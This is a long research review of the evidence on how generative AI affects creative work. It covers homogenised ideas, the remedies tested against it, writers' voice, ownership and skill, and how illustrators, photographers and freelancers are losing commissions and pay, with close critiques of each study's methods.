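There is very little evidence on professionals. None of the 2026 experiments on writing with AI specifically recruited professional novelists, screenwriters or illustrators, and neither did Doshi and Hauser. Most participants signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and wrote a page or less.

Professionals might resist the effect better because they have more ideas of their own, more time to edit and a reputation to protect. Ajay Chowdhury, who discards about 95% of ChatGPT's plot suggestions, is unlikely to behave like someone finishing a 20-minute task for a small fee. But deadlines can push professionals towards the first usable idea, and heavy users may come to rely on the tools more. Although the Chinese painters became less worried about homogenisation, that doesn't show whether professionals resist it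 better.

The best field data come from Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*. They studied 31,076 people who posted digital art on a large platform between August 2021 and December 2023, comparing those who adopted image generators with similar artists who did not. They represented each picture's subject as a vector, drew a boundary around each group's subjects, like a rubber band stretched around pins, and counted the pictures at the corners of the boundary as new ideas.

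After Stable Diffusion 1.5 appeared in October 2022, the AI users' boundary grew faster than the other artists', and the AI users contributed more new ideas in total because they made many more pictures. A smaller share of their pictures contained new ideas. For example, an artist who used to make 10 pictures with two new ideas might now make 40 with four, which would double the total but lower the share from 20% to 10%.

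New ideas also came from a wider range of people. Among artists who later used AI, the top 10% produced nearly 35% of the group's new ideas before image generators. By the end of 2023, the share of the top 10% was about 23%, while among artists who didn't use AI it stayed above 30%.

These results are compatible with the experiments, because the boundary depends on the most unusual pictures and doesn't measure how many pictures cluster in the middle. Image generators may have produced both more strange pictures and a much larger number of ordinary ones. But the artists chose whether to use AI, and matching them with similar artists can't rule out that adopters were already keener to experiment. The artists were also people who posted on an art platform, and not necessarily professionals.

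A better test would randomly assign AI assistants to some published novelists and not others, follow both groups for a year or more, and compare the plots and prose of their finished books. It would need many novelists, because one unusual book could hide any effect in a small group.

### Which remedies bring variety back?

The remedy with the best support from experiments on people is for writers to supply the idea themselves and rewrite what the model produces. Varied prompts can have a large effect too, but researchers have tested them mainly on models working alone. Terwiesch and colleagues' tests on product ideas give the clearest comparison:

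| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, given random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems the students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, given random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft ideas and then make them more varied | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, plain request for 100 ideas at a time | 0.679 |
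| GPT-4o, told twice to make existing ideas bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each separate conversation | 0.452 |

The last row is the most worrying for writers. A model can avoid repeating itself when it lists 100 ideas in one conversation, but it can't do this across 100 separate conversations, which is the situation when writers each ask a chatbot for one idea. Asking for a long list and choosing an idea far down it may help, though Terwiesch and colleagues did not test that directly.

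Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept making products bolder in the same way, by adding scents. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, helps only up to a point. GPT-4o's diversity score rose from 0.618 at the lowest temperature to 0.679 at the usual one. When Dong and Yakura ran a smaller version of the model at twice the usual temperature, about one word in seven was gibberish.

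Using different models helps less than the table suggests. The pool of four models scored 0.763, but one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 0.756 alone, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o could have come from choosing a better model. A novelist who switches to another chatbot may also get much the same plot, since Xu and colleagues found that story events often recurred when a different model wrote the continuation.

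Giving models personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, has had mixed results. In Azad and Baten's tests, a range of personalities increased diversity in eight of nine cases. GPT-5.4's score for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93, close to human variety. But Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of business ideas and found that random personas had made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons.

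The details behind a persona may matter more than the persona itself. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), researchers generated fiction using invented author biographies and more complex prompts. For fiction in the style of prize nominees, this cut average similarity from 0.682 with basic prompts to 0.580. The generated texts were more varied within a genre than human ones, so AI fiction need not lack variety. But the researchers supplied 233 different biographies, and texts from the same biography were much more alike (0.71). A writer can similarly give the model details of her own book, which other users won't have.

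Developers could also build variety into the tools. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tests a technique that steers a model away from its usual answers. The technique increased the diversity of meaning in the output by 85–167%, and the 16 people who tried it rated the results as more useful and more coherent than ordinary output. The trial was too small to show whether the technique would make finished stories more varied, and it might not if writers keep choosing the suggestions that feel most familiar.

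## Do users lose their own voice or skill?

Writers and artists worry that work made with AI will stop sounding like them, that it will stop feeling like theirs, and that they will get worse at working without help. Experiments support the first two worries fairly well when the tool does much of the writing. The third is much harder to judge because hardly anyone has tested writers' or artists' unaided skill more than a month after they used AI.

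### How AI changes a writer's voice

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write much of the essay, while the others mostly asked it for information or advice, or didn't use it.

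The heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as essays written without AI, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher (a rise from 20% to 34% would be an example). Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs. But they were just as satisfied with their essays, and reported struggling about as much to write them.

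People chose how heavily to use the tool, so those with no strong opinion about money may simply have been more willing to let it write. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI, but that comparison has the same weakness.

A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

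| Who revised the essay | Change in pronouns | Change in adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Usually under 5% | Usually under 5% |
| A model asked for a general revision | Down 40–60% | Up 57–90% |
| A model asked for only necessary corrections | Down 31–56% | Up 40–87% |

Some of the edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Across the essays, the students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction.

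The students never saw the models' versions, so this test can't show whether they would have caught such changes. Novelists would probably catch them if they approved corrections one at a time, but might not if they pasted in a chapter and accepted the corrected version.

### When a text stops feeling like the writer's

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) tested how a person's sense of authorship depends on how much they write. In the first experiment, 31 people each produced four stories of 150–200 words. They wrote one story themselves and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the others from prompts of different lengths. A second experiment, with 34 other people, used longer prompts. Participants rated how much each story felt like their own, from 1 to 7.

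| What the participant wrote | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | – |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| A prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| A prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Longer prompts made people feel more like the story's author because they put more of the plot into them, but the benefit stopped once prompts were about as long as the story. Even people whose prompts were longer than the finished story felt less like its author than when they wrote alone. But they could submit only one prompt and could not edit the result. Writers who revise heavily may feel more ownership, as some of Fabula's testers did.

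Shorter suggestions don't necessarily preserve writers' sense of ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people an editor that suggested one sentence at a time, and only when they asked. Their sense of ownership was still 0.85 to 1 point lower on a 7-point scale than when they wrote without AI. Part of the gap may come from the kind of document, because they wrote an email without AI but a proposal and a cover letter with it.

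The team also gave a randomly chosen half of the participants suggestions matched to a sample of their own writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, but it also raised the share of AI text in their documents by about five percentage points. A developer could therefore make writers feel more ownership of their documents while its tool does more of the writing.

AI help that improves a text can also make it feel less like the writer's own. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people wrote short arguments. Whole-paragraph suggestions improved their writing, but single-sentence suggestions did not. Using the AI tool moderately reduced people's sense of ownership and their satisfaction.

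Limiting the help might be a compromise. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) found that five of eight students limited to three chatbot prompts would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of eight with unlimited access. That is a difference of three people, and the limited chatbot was also set up to give general guidance instead of direct answers. Students with unlimited access took about 30 minutes on average, longer than the 23 or so taken by students without AI.

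People may put their name to a text they don't feel they wrote. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text but avoided publicly naming AI as its author.

### How a generated picture can limit a sketch

Designers use the term "fixation" for getting stuck on one example or line of thought. In an experiment in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar after seeing an example. Those who used an image generator produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used image search or had no help, according to *Inkspire* (2025), a paper about a sketching tool for designers.

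The way participants worked suggests why. They put words from the brief and features of the example into their prompts, the generator drew those features, and participants then copied them into their sketches. Some moved away from the original example but then became fixated on the generated pictures. Sketches also tended to be more like the example when the generated pictures were more like it. That correlation doesn't prove the pictures caused the similarity, because someone already fixated on the example would probably write prompts that reproduced it.

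*Inkspire* notes that other experiments have produced conflicting results. Possible remedies for fixation include rougher pictures and analogies from unrelated subjects. Fixation could also affect illustrators who refuse the tools if clients send AI-generated images with a brief, because the illustrators then see a finished-looking answer before they start drawing. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects professionals' work.

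### What happens when people work without the tool

Fixation is a bigger problem if it continues after the designer stops using the program. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran two randomised experiments with 1,100 people in total to test whether the effects of AI help last.

In the first, 460 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a tire or a pair of pants. For three rounds, one group worked alone, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did another round without help. In that round, people who had seen strategies produced less original ideas than those who had always worked alone, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. People who had seen ideas did not differ significantly from those who had always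 worked alone.

In the second experiment, 640 people had to find a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". Some got answers from GPT-4o, and others got related words as hints. When the help stopped, those who had received hints scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had always worked alone. Those who had received answers again showed no significant difference.

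The people who did worse were those who still had to do most of the thinking, which doesn't fit the common fear that people lose their creativity when a machine gives them the answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the hints and strategies may have tired people because reading and using them took more effort. The help was also fixed text rather than a conversation. The experiments gave people only a few minutes of exposure, so they can't show that getting answers is harmless over a longer period.

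*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found immediate harm from direct answers in arithmetic. In the study, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available for the first 12. When the help stopped, the people who had been given it did worse and were less persistent. But people can do badly just after losing help because they are tired, distracted or reluctant to make an effort, so it would take a later test to show that they had lost skill.

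### Tests after a day, a week and a month

In *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments on creative tasks. They randomly assigned 61 Chinese students to do daily tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days, then tested everyone without it the next day and about a month later.

On the last day with ChatGPT, its users scored 39.8 for the novelty of their ideas, compared with 14.8 for the other group. The next day, without it, they scored 17.6 and the others 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance. They had lost most of their advantage but had not fallen behind, and a month later they were still no worse, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they were significantly better on novelty. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but the scores for individual creativity don't support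 this.

The better evidence is about how similar the students' ideas were. Before the experiment, ideas within the two groups were about equally similar (0.35 and 0.36). A month after it ended, similarity was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others. The former users had apparently kept some habits from using the tool, but not the advantage it gave them. The one-month result comes from a single task, finding uses for a sponge, so it needs repeating.

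Other delayed tests showed that people had learned from AI. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing and randomly assigned them to practise on a cover letter with an AI tool, practise alone or not practise. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI typed about a quarter as much during practice but wrote better letters in the test. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The advantage was just as large the next day.

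In a later experiment, people who only saw an AI-revised cover letter improved as much as people who had practised with the tool. They seem to have learned by imitating a good example, much as the designers imitated generated pictures. Raters scored the letters on the same five principles the tool was built to apply, so writing more like the tool counted as improvement. Imitation is useful for a cover letter, but a novelist who picked up the tool's habits this way might say she had lost her voice.

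How people use the tool may matter too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A week later, all of them wrote about the topic again without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI the first time wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. The benefits tended to last for students who had asked AI to explain things, while those who had it draft their essays lost their initial improvement. The students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

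*PAUSE* (2026) summarises an MIT Media Lab study in which 54 people wrote essays while researchers recorded their brain activity. Those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. Poor recall fits with a weak sense of ownership. The study is sometimes cited as evidence of mental decline, but Lira and colleagues point out that the MIT researchers did not test how well people could write without AI.

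### Freelancers who correct instead of create

In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers can lose skill because of how their clients use AI, even if they never choose to use it. Clients generate routine work with AI, then hire a freelancer to find and fix its faults for less than they used to pay for original work. Employees may get training from their companies, but freelancers develop their skills mainly through paid jobs. A content writer who spends the week correcting drafts gets less practice at writing them. Rajpal expects improved AI to take over the correcting as well, which would leave that writer without the old skill or a new one to replace it.

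Rajpal's argument relies on reported experience rather than measurements of skill. Its sources are interviews from an unfinished study and published research, much of it about demand and pay. They don't show that freelancers write worse after two years of correcting AI drafts.

Rajpal's main precedent is translation, where many professionals had moved from translating to correcting machine output well before ChatGPT. Like one of the CREAATIF respondents, Rajpal notes that this work pays less but can be harder than translating from scratch. If so, the lower pay doesn't mean the work takes less skill. Translators may still lose the ability to compose sentences from scratch because they practise it less. Comparing the skills of translators who have spent years correcting machine output with those of colleagues who still translate from scratch would give some idea of whether this happens.

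### Do skills disappear or move?

Earlier tools also made some skills less necessary. A digital painter may never learn to mix pigments, but few people would say she can't paint. Lira and colleagues cite research showing that drivers who rely on satellite navigation have poorer spatial memory, but most still reach their destinations. A writer who drafts less may become better at directing a tool, choosing among versions and editing.

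In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) also compare AI with satellite navigation, but as a warning. They propose that regular help from AI weakens people's ability to generate ideas, and outline ways to test this but don't report results. Unlike a driver, who can follow directions without knowing the city, an editor has to know what a good sentence looks like, and may have learned that by writing many bad ones.

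The idea that skill moves from making to judging therefore holds only if people can still judge well without much practice at making. Evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt this. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of several colonoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, and recognising a growth is very different from judging a paragraph. But the doctors seem to have become worse at noticing things, a skill writers also need to catch a reversed comparison or a borrowed plot.

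The reply is also more convincing for professionals who already have a skill than for beginners who might never acquire it. An experienced illustrator who stops sketching may need a few weeks to regain the skill, while a student who has always started from generated pictures would have to learn it for the first time.

Researchers could test this by following several hundred working writers and several hundred writing students for at least three years. They would randomly assign half of each group to start their projects with AI drafts and the other half to write first drafts themselves. Twice a year, everyone would write a piece without AI and correct a faulty AI draft. Judges who didn't know who had used AI would rate both, and readers familiar with each writer's earlier work would try to recognise the new piece. At the end, the AI group would work without AI for three months.

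If that group wrote worse alone but corrected drafts better, their skill would have shifted from writing to correcting. If they did worse at both and three months of practice didn't help, they would have lost skill. If only the students fell behind, the main danger would be to people still learning to write.

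## Are creative workers losing commissions, jobs and pay?

Some creative workers are losing commissions and income to generative AI, and freelance writers, translators and illustrators seem to be losing the most. Yet US statistics up to 2024 show no measurable fall in artists' average earnings, and Adobe has found an increase in advertisements for creative jobs. The findings differ mainly because they cover different groups of people in different years. Few sources can separate the effects of AI from those of other problems in publishing, film and photography.

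### What illustrators report

新京报 reports that 46% of 549 illustrators in the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half of the 2026 respondents had earned less from illustration over the past year. Clients had pressed 31% to accept lower fees and asked 27% to deliver faster.

Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over the year, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. A loss of £5,000 is 40% of the £12,500 a year that British artists who work mainly in the visual arts typically earn from self-employment, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow.

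The Association of Illustrators' invitation to this survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, used an open link and asked readers to share it with illustrators, agents, educators, graduates and creative networks, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The invitation said the association would use the answers in campaigning and in conversations with government. It also invited people whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes responding.

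The rise from 32% to 46% may partly reflect a change in who answered. The association's report also draws on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, and if the 32% comes from that survey, the earlier sample was about nine times as large. In 2026, 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. An overall figure of 46% means that about 42% of respondents belonged to the first group. If 20% had, the overall figure would have been about 41%. But even 36% is higher than the 2025 figure of 32%, so a different mix of these two groups probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

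An older survey by the Society of Authors found a lower figure. In January 2024, the society asked its 12,500 members and other authors about AI and received nearly 800 replies, according to Theatre Fullstop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators losing work*. Among those who replied, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators had lost work. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework* gives the same two percentages from *Brave New World?*, the joint report of January 2026. The joint report therefore appears to have reused two-year-old figures that predate much of the improvement in image generators. The joint report also says that 43% of literary translators had earned less because of AI, slightly more than the 39% of novelists who told Collett the same.

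The Association of Illustrators warns against blaming AI for everything, since illustrators also face a weak economy and years of cuts to creative budgets. CREATe's figures support this warning. Visual artists' median self-employment income fell by 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023, and clients had no image generators for most of that time. An illustrator whose income fell again in 2026 may have lost more commissions to publishers' smaller budgets than to AI.

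### Photographers who lost work and earned more

About 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members (a low response rate of 20%) answered its January 2026 survey, and 58% of them said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* reports that the share was also 58% in early 2025, up from 30% in September 2024.

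Fifty-eight per cent of the 600 respondents is 348 people. The share of all 3,000 members who had lost work would be about 12% if none of the 2,400 who didn't reply had lost any, and about 92% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't show where between them the true share is. The total of 3,000 may also be the wrong one to use, because the Association of Photographers' members include students, agencies and affiliated businesses.

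The financial figures are much less reliable than the 58%. The association said in its press release that photographers' income is "down by 142%", which would make their income negative. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports that the average loss photographers reported rose by 142%, from £14,400 to £34,900. PetaPixel gives a total loss of "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", and the dollar amount suggests that the association meant £1.012 million. Dividing that by the average loss gives about 29 people. In a group that small, one photographer who lost £250,000 instead of £50,000 would raise the average by almost £7,000.

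PhotoWorkout estimates that the whole membership lost £104.7 million. This figure is the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by 3,000 members, as though every member had lost that much, but 42% of respondents had not reported losing any commissions to AI.

The reported 65% fall in licensed pictures has a similar problem. PhotoWorkout gives totals of roughly 1.8 million pictures in 2025 and 628,000 in 2026, and averages of 10,500 and 4,800 per person. These figures imply that about 171 people answered the question in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so part of the fall came from having fewer respondents. The average per person fell by about 54%, which would still mean a very bad year for photographers unless those who answered in 2026 were ones who usually license fewer pictures.

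Respondents also reported a 10% rise in income. This is consistent with the 58%, because a photographer who loses one commission can win another, and average income can rise even when most photographers earn less. For example, if ten photographers each earn £40,000, and six then lose £3,000 each while the other four gain £14,500 each, average income rises by 10%. PhotoWorkout suggests that the photographers still in business took on more commercial work to make up for what they lost. The survey would also have missed anyone who had given up photography and let their membership lapse.

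### How researchers estimate what AI changed

Online marketplaces record every job post and payment, so researchers who use this data don't have to rely on surveys. They still have to estimate what would have happened without generative AI. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a kind of work that AI can do with the change over the same period in work that it can't.

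In this made-up example, a chatbot arrives on a marketplace where clients hire both writers and people to film events:

| Kind of work | Posts per month before | Posts per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Filming events | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −200 |

Writing lost 300 posts, while filming lost 100, perhaps because the economy slowed. If writing would have lost 100 for the same reason, the chatbot caused the other 200 losses, leaving writing posts 22% below the 900 that clients would otherwise have published. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 300 to the chatbot.

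The estimate assumes that writing and filming would have followed the same trend without the chatbot. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate is also wrong if the chatbot affects both kinds of work. If AI was responsible for 50 of the 100 lost filming posts, the true loss in writing is 250, and the method underestimates it. If clients use the money they save on writing to commission more filming, the method overestimates the loss. Lin used the same kind of comparison to study DeviantArt, with craft makers as the comparison group.

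### Fewer jobs on freelance marketplaces

Hui and colleagues used this method on an online freelance marketplace. After the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in the occupations most affected by AI got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less than they would have if their work had followed the trend in less affected occupations, which implies that they earned about 3% less per job on average. That fits what some of Hasan's Bangladeshi freelancers said about clients using AI as a reason to offer less.

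Demirci and colleagues counted clients' job posts and found a bigger effect. Posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21% compared with posts for jobs that depend more on manual skills. After image generators became available, posts for image creation fell by 17%.

Teutloff and colleagues looked at narrower groups of skills and found that demand for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20–50%. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of this research by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, including Teutloff, reports that online demand for AI-specific work grew, while beginners lost work even in fields where AI mostly helps people instead of replacing them.

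A 2% fall and a 50% fall can both be right. If product descriptions make up a tenth of all writing jobs and demand for them halves, writing as a whole shrinks by only 5%. The figure for the narrow group is more useful to someone who writes only product descriptions. The studies also measured different things. A job post may never lead to a hire, whereas Hui and colleagues looked at the work freelancers got.

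These studies cover only about the first year after ChatGPT's release, and the models have improved greatly since. They also cover only marketplaces where clients buy mostly small, clearly specified tasks from strangers. A novelist's agent or a magazine's art director hires very differently, partly on reputation.

### Higher sales, fewer human sellers

Goldberg and Lam studied an image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated pictures. Total sales rose, but the generated pictures displaced human creators. The researchers warn that smaller niche markets are particularly at risk.

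For example, a marketplace might sell 1,000 human-made pictures a month before it admits generated ones, and 1,300 pictures a month afterwards, of which 500 are generated and 800 are human-made. The company's sales would rise by 30% and buyers would have more to choose from, but human creators would sell 20% fewer pictures. Reporting only total sales would hide that decline.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, by Kim, Jin and Lee, examines Pixiv, a site for manga- and anime-style art. It found that among creators who did not adopt AI as their main tool, illustrators uploaded significantly fewer works after a prominent image generator launched. Comics artists cut back less, which Kim, Jin and Lee attribute to the need for a consistent style from panel to panel. The study measured uploads rather than commissions, and artists may post less for reasons unrelated to income, such as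 fear that their work will be used to train AI.

The need for consistency between panels may not protect comics artists for long. Comics artists in the Association of Illustrators' survey also reported losing work, and clients had hired some of them to redraw or refine generated art (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho para a IA*).

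### No measurable fall in US artists' earnings up to 2024

National statistics cover many people who never use a freelance marketplace. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) uses US data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that are more exposed to language models with those that are less exposed. Its year-by-year difference-in-differences method shows whether the gap between the two groups was already changing before ChatGPT and how it changed afterwards.

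Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives these examples of exposure scores:

| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | about 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | about 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | about 0.18 |
| Dancers | about 0.04 |

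In data employers gave to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, earnings in the more exposed occupations rose very slightly compared with the others, possibly by chance. Employment in some of them grew more slowly in 2023. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which includes freelancers, earnings rose modestly in 2023, but the gain partly faded in 2024.

In the same survey, artists in the exposed occupations were working longer hours, so the result on earnings is less comforting. If someone earns 1% more for working 4% longer, their hourly pay has fallen by about 3%. Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, recognises that AI may increase the time a job takes before pay rises to match. But hours began rising in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, so ChatGPT can't have started the increase.

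An effect may exist even if it is too small or too variable to measure. Makridis said in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* that "the standard errors were high", meaning that the data are compatible with a fairly wide range of effects. The comparison would also miss a loss that affected all artists equally, just as the example above would miss lost writing posts if filming had lost the same number to AI.

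The scores may also put illustrators in the wrong group, because they measure exposure to language models and an illustrator's main competitor is an image generator. Average earnings leave out people who are no longer artists, such as an animator who takes a full-time job in a school. If the lowest-paid animators leave first, the average for those who remain goes up.

### Two hundred thousand jobs in four years

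More recent figures look much worse. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in US creative industries over four years, including about 50,000 in the final year. Only the recessions of 2001 and 2008 brought comparable losses, and there is no general recession now.

Nearly half of the losses were in film and sound recording. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, almost a third of the industry's total, and publishing lost more than 70,000. Every digital branch of the arts lost jobs, while in-person entertainment kept growing. Politano considers this contrast perhaps the clearest evidence that AI played a part, because AI can't easily replace in-person entertainment.

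The argument is an informal difference-in-differences, which assumes that the industries compared would have followed the same trend without generative AI. That is doubtful here. Publishing and live performance were already on different trends, because newspapers and magazines had been losing jobs for decades before ChatGPT. Audiences have moved from television to social media creators' videos, which hurts studios much more than concert halls. Concerts and theatres may also have been growing quickly because they were still recovering from the pandemic.

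Politano names other causes, including Hollywood mergers and the movement of production to other countries. Media companies are secretive about their use of AI, partly because they fear a public backlash and partly because using it could weaken their copyrights. A laid-off storyboard artist may therefore be unable to find out whether an image generator contributed to the layoff.

The timing of the job losses is another reason for caution about blaming AI. Creative industries lost roughly 50,000 jobs a year throughout the period, although the tools of 2022 could do far less than those of 2026. If AI had been the main cause from the start, losses should have begun slowly and then sped up. They did speed up in the most recent months, which fits a growing effect from AI, but cancelled productions could also explain a few months of faster losses. The evidence for an AI effect is stronger in graphic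 design than in film or publishing, because the downturn in design followed several stable years and image generators can do some of the work.

### Adobe's count of job advertisements

Adobe, which sells generative AI tools, is more optimistic about the job market. Its *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that US postings for creative professionals rose from about 10,500 in September 2025 to about 11,300 in April 2026. Adobe describes this as creative work being redistributed, not creative workers being replaced.

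Adobe took the September postings from the job site Indeed and the portfolio sites Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe used postings collected by another company, Revelio Labs, for April. This change of source could easily account for a difference of 8%. Hiring may also vary by season, and Adobe has no figure for the previous April to compare with.

Even if both counts were accurate, most of the growth would have been in postings that listed AI skills. Their share rose from 10% in September (about 1,050 postings) to 15% in April (about 1,700), which accounts for around 650 of the total increase of 800. Postings that did not mention AI skills rose by only about 150, or less than 2%, so someone who refuses to use the tools would have found barely more jobs to apply for in April than in September.

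Job postings also don't count commissions, and creative workers interviewed by Adobe described losing some. Several were getting less social media work because clients now generated it themselves. People who make commercials described preparing pitches in two or three days.

Adobe also estimates that about 12 million Americans are training for creative work, roughly three times the number of current creative professionals and students on creative courses combined. Many will probably never work in a creative field, but if even a small fraction do, they could push down pay while job postings rise.

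Adobe has an interest in showing that AI and creative employment can grow together. It discloses that the source changed and acknowledges that a posting is not a hire. Without those disclosures, nobody outside the company could have spotted the weakness. The comparison is still too weak to count as evidence that creative employment is growing.

### Why the sources disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whom each source counts.

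| Evidence | Whom or what it counts | Latest data | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators' and photographers' surveys | People who chose to answer, many of them freelance | 2026 | People with little to report, and those who have left |
| Freelance marketplaces | Small online jobs | About 2023 | Commissions through agents and regular clients |
| Makridis | Artists in the US, by occupation | 2024 | People who have left the occupation, and recent effects |
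| Politano | Jobs in US creative industries | 2026 | Many freelancers, and designers in other industries |
| Adobe | Advertisements for creative jobs in the US | April 2026 | Commissions, pay and whether anyone was hired |

The most important difference is between freelancers and employees. Suppose a publisher employs ten designers and commissions 200 covers a year from freelance illustrators, then starts generating 60 of those covers with AI. The designers keep their jobs and may be busier, because they now do the prompting and corrections. Employment statistics show no change, although freelancers have lost 30% of the publisher's commissions. A company can also stop commissioning a freelancer without giving notice, redundancy pay or a reason.

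Makridis's data end in 2024, and most of the 14-point rise in illustrators' reported losses came after that. Nobody yet has national earnings data for artists recent enough to confirm or contradict what illustrators said in 2026. His finding is good evidence against the prediction that artists' incomes would collapse as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but it is weak evidence about the period that worries illustrators now.

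The effects may also differ between countries. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, studies in Denmark found labour-market effects smaller than 1%, whereas American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior employees by 13%. Those figures cover all kinds of work, but they are a reason not to assume that a fall in California predicts one in London.

Averages can obscure the difference between creative workers who gain from AI tools and those who lose. In *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, May (2026) reports that the design company Envato surveyed 1,033 creatives and found that 58% used AI every day, but only one in four reported any financial benefit. The Contra freelancers who told Hopkins and colleagues that they earned more with AI may belong to that minority. If most users save time but don't earn more, clients are probably getting much of the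 benefit through lower prices or faster delivery.

### Who is losing the most

The evidence of losses is strongest for freelancers who write or translate short, routine texts. Marketplace records and the Society of Authors' survey both show losses. The marketplace studies compared this work with other freelance work over the same period, so a weak economy is unlikely to explain all of the losses. Beginners probably lose more than established writers, because beginners often start with short texts that have clear instructions.

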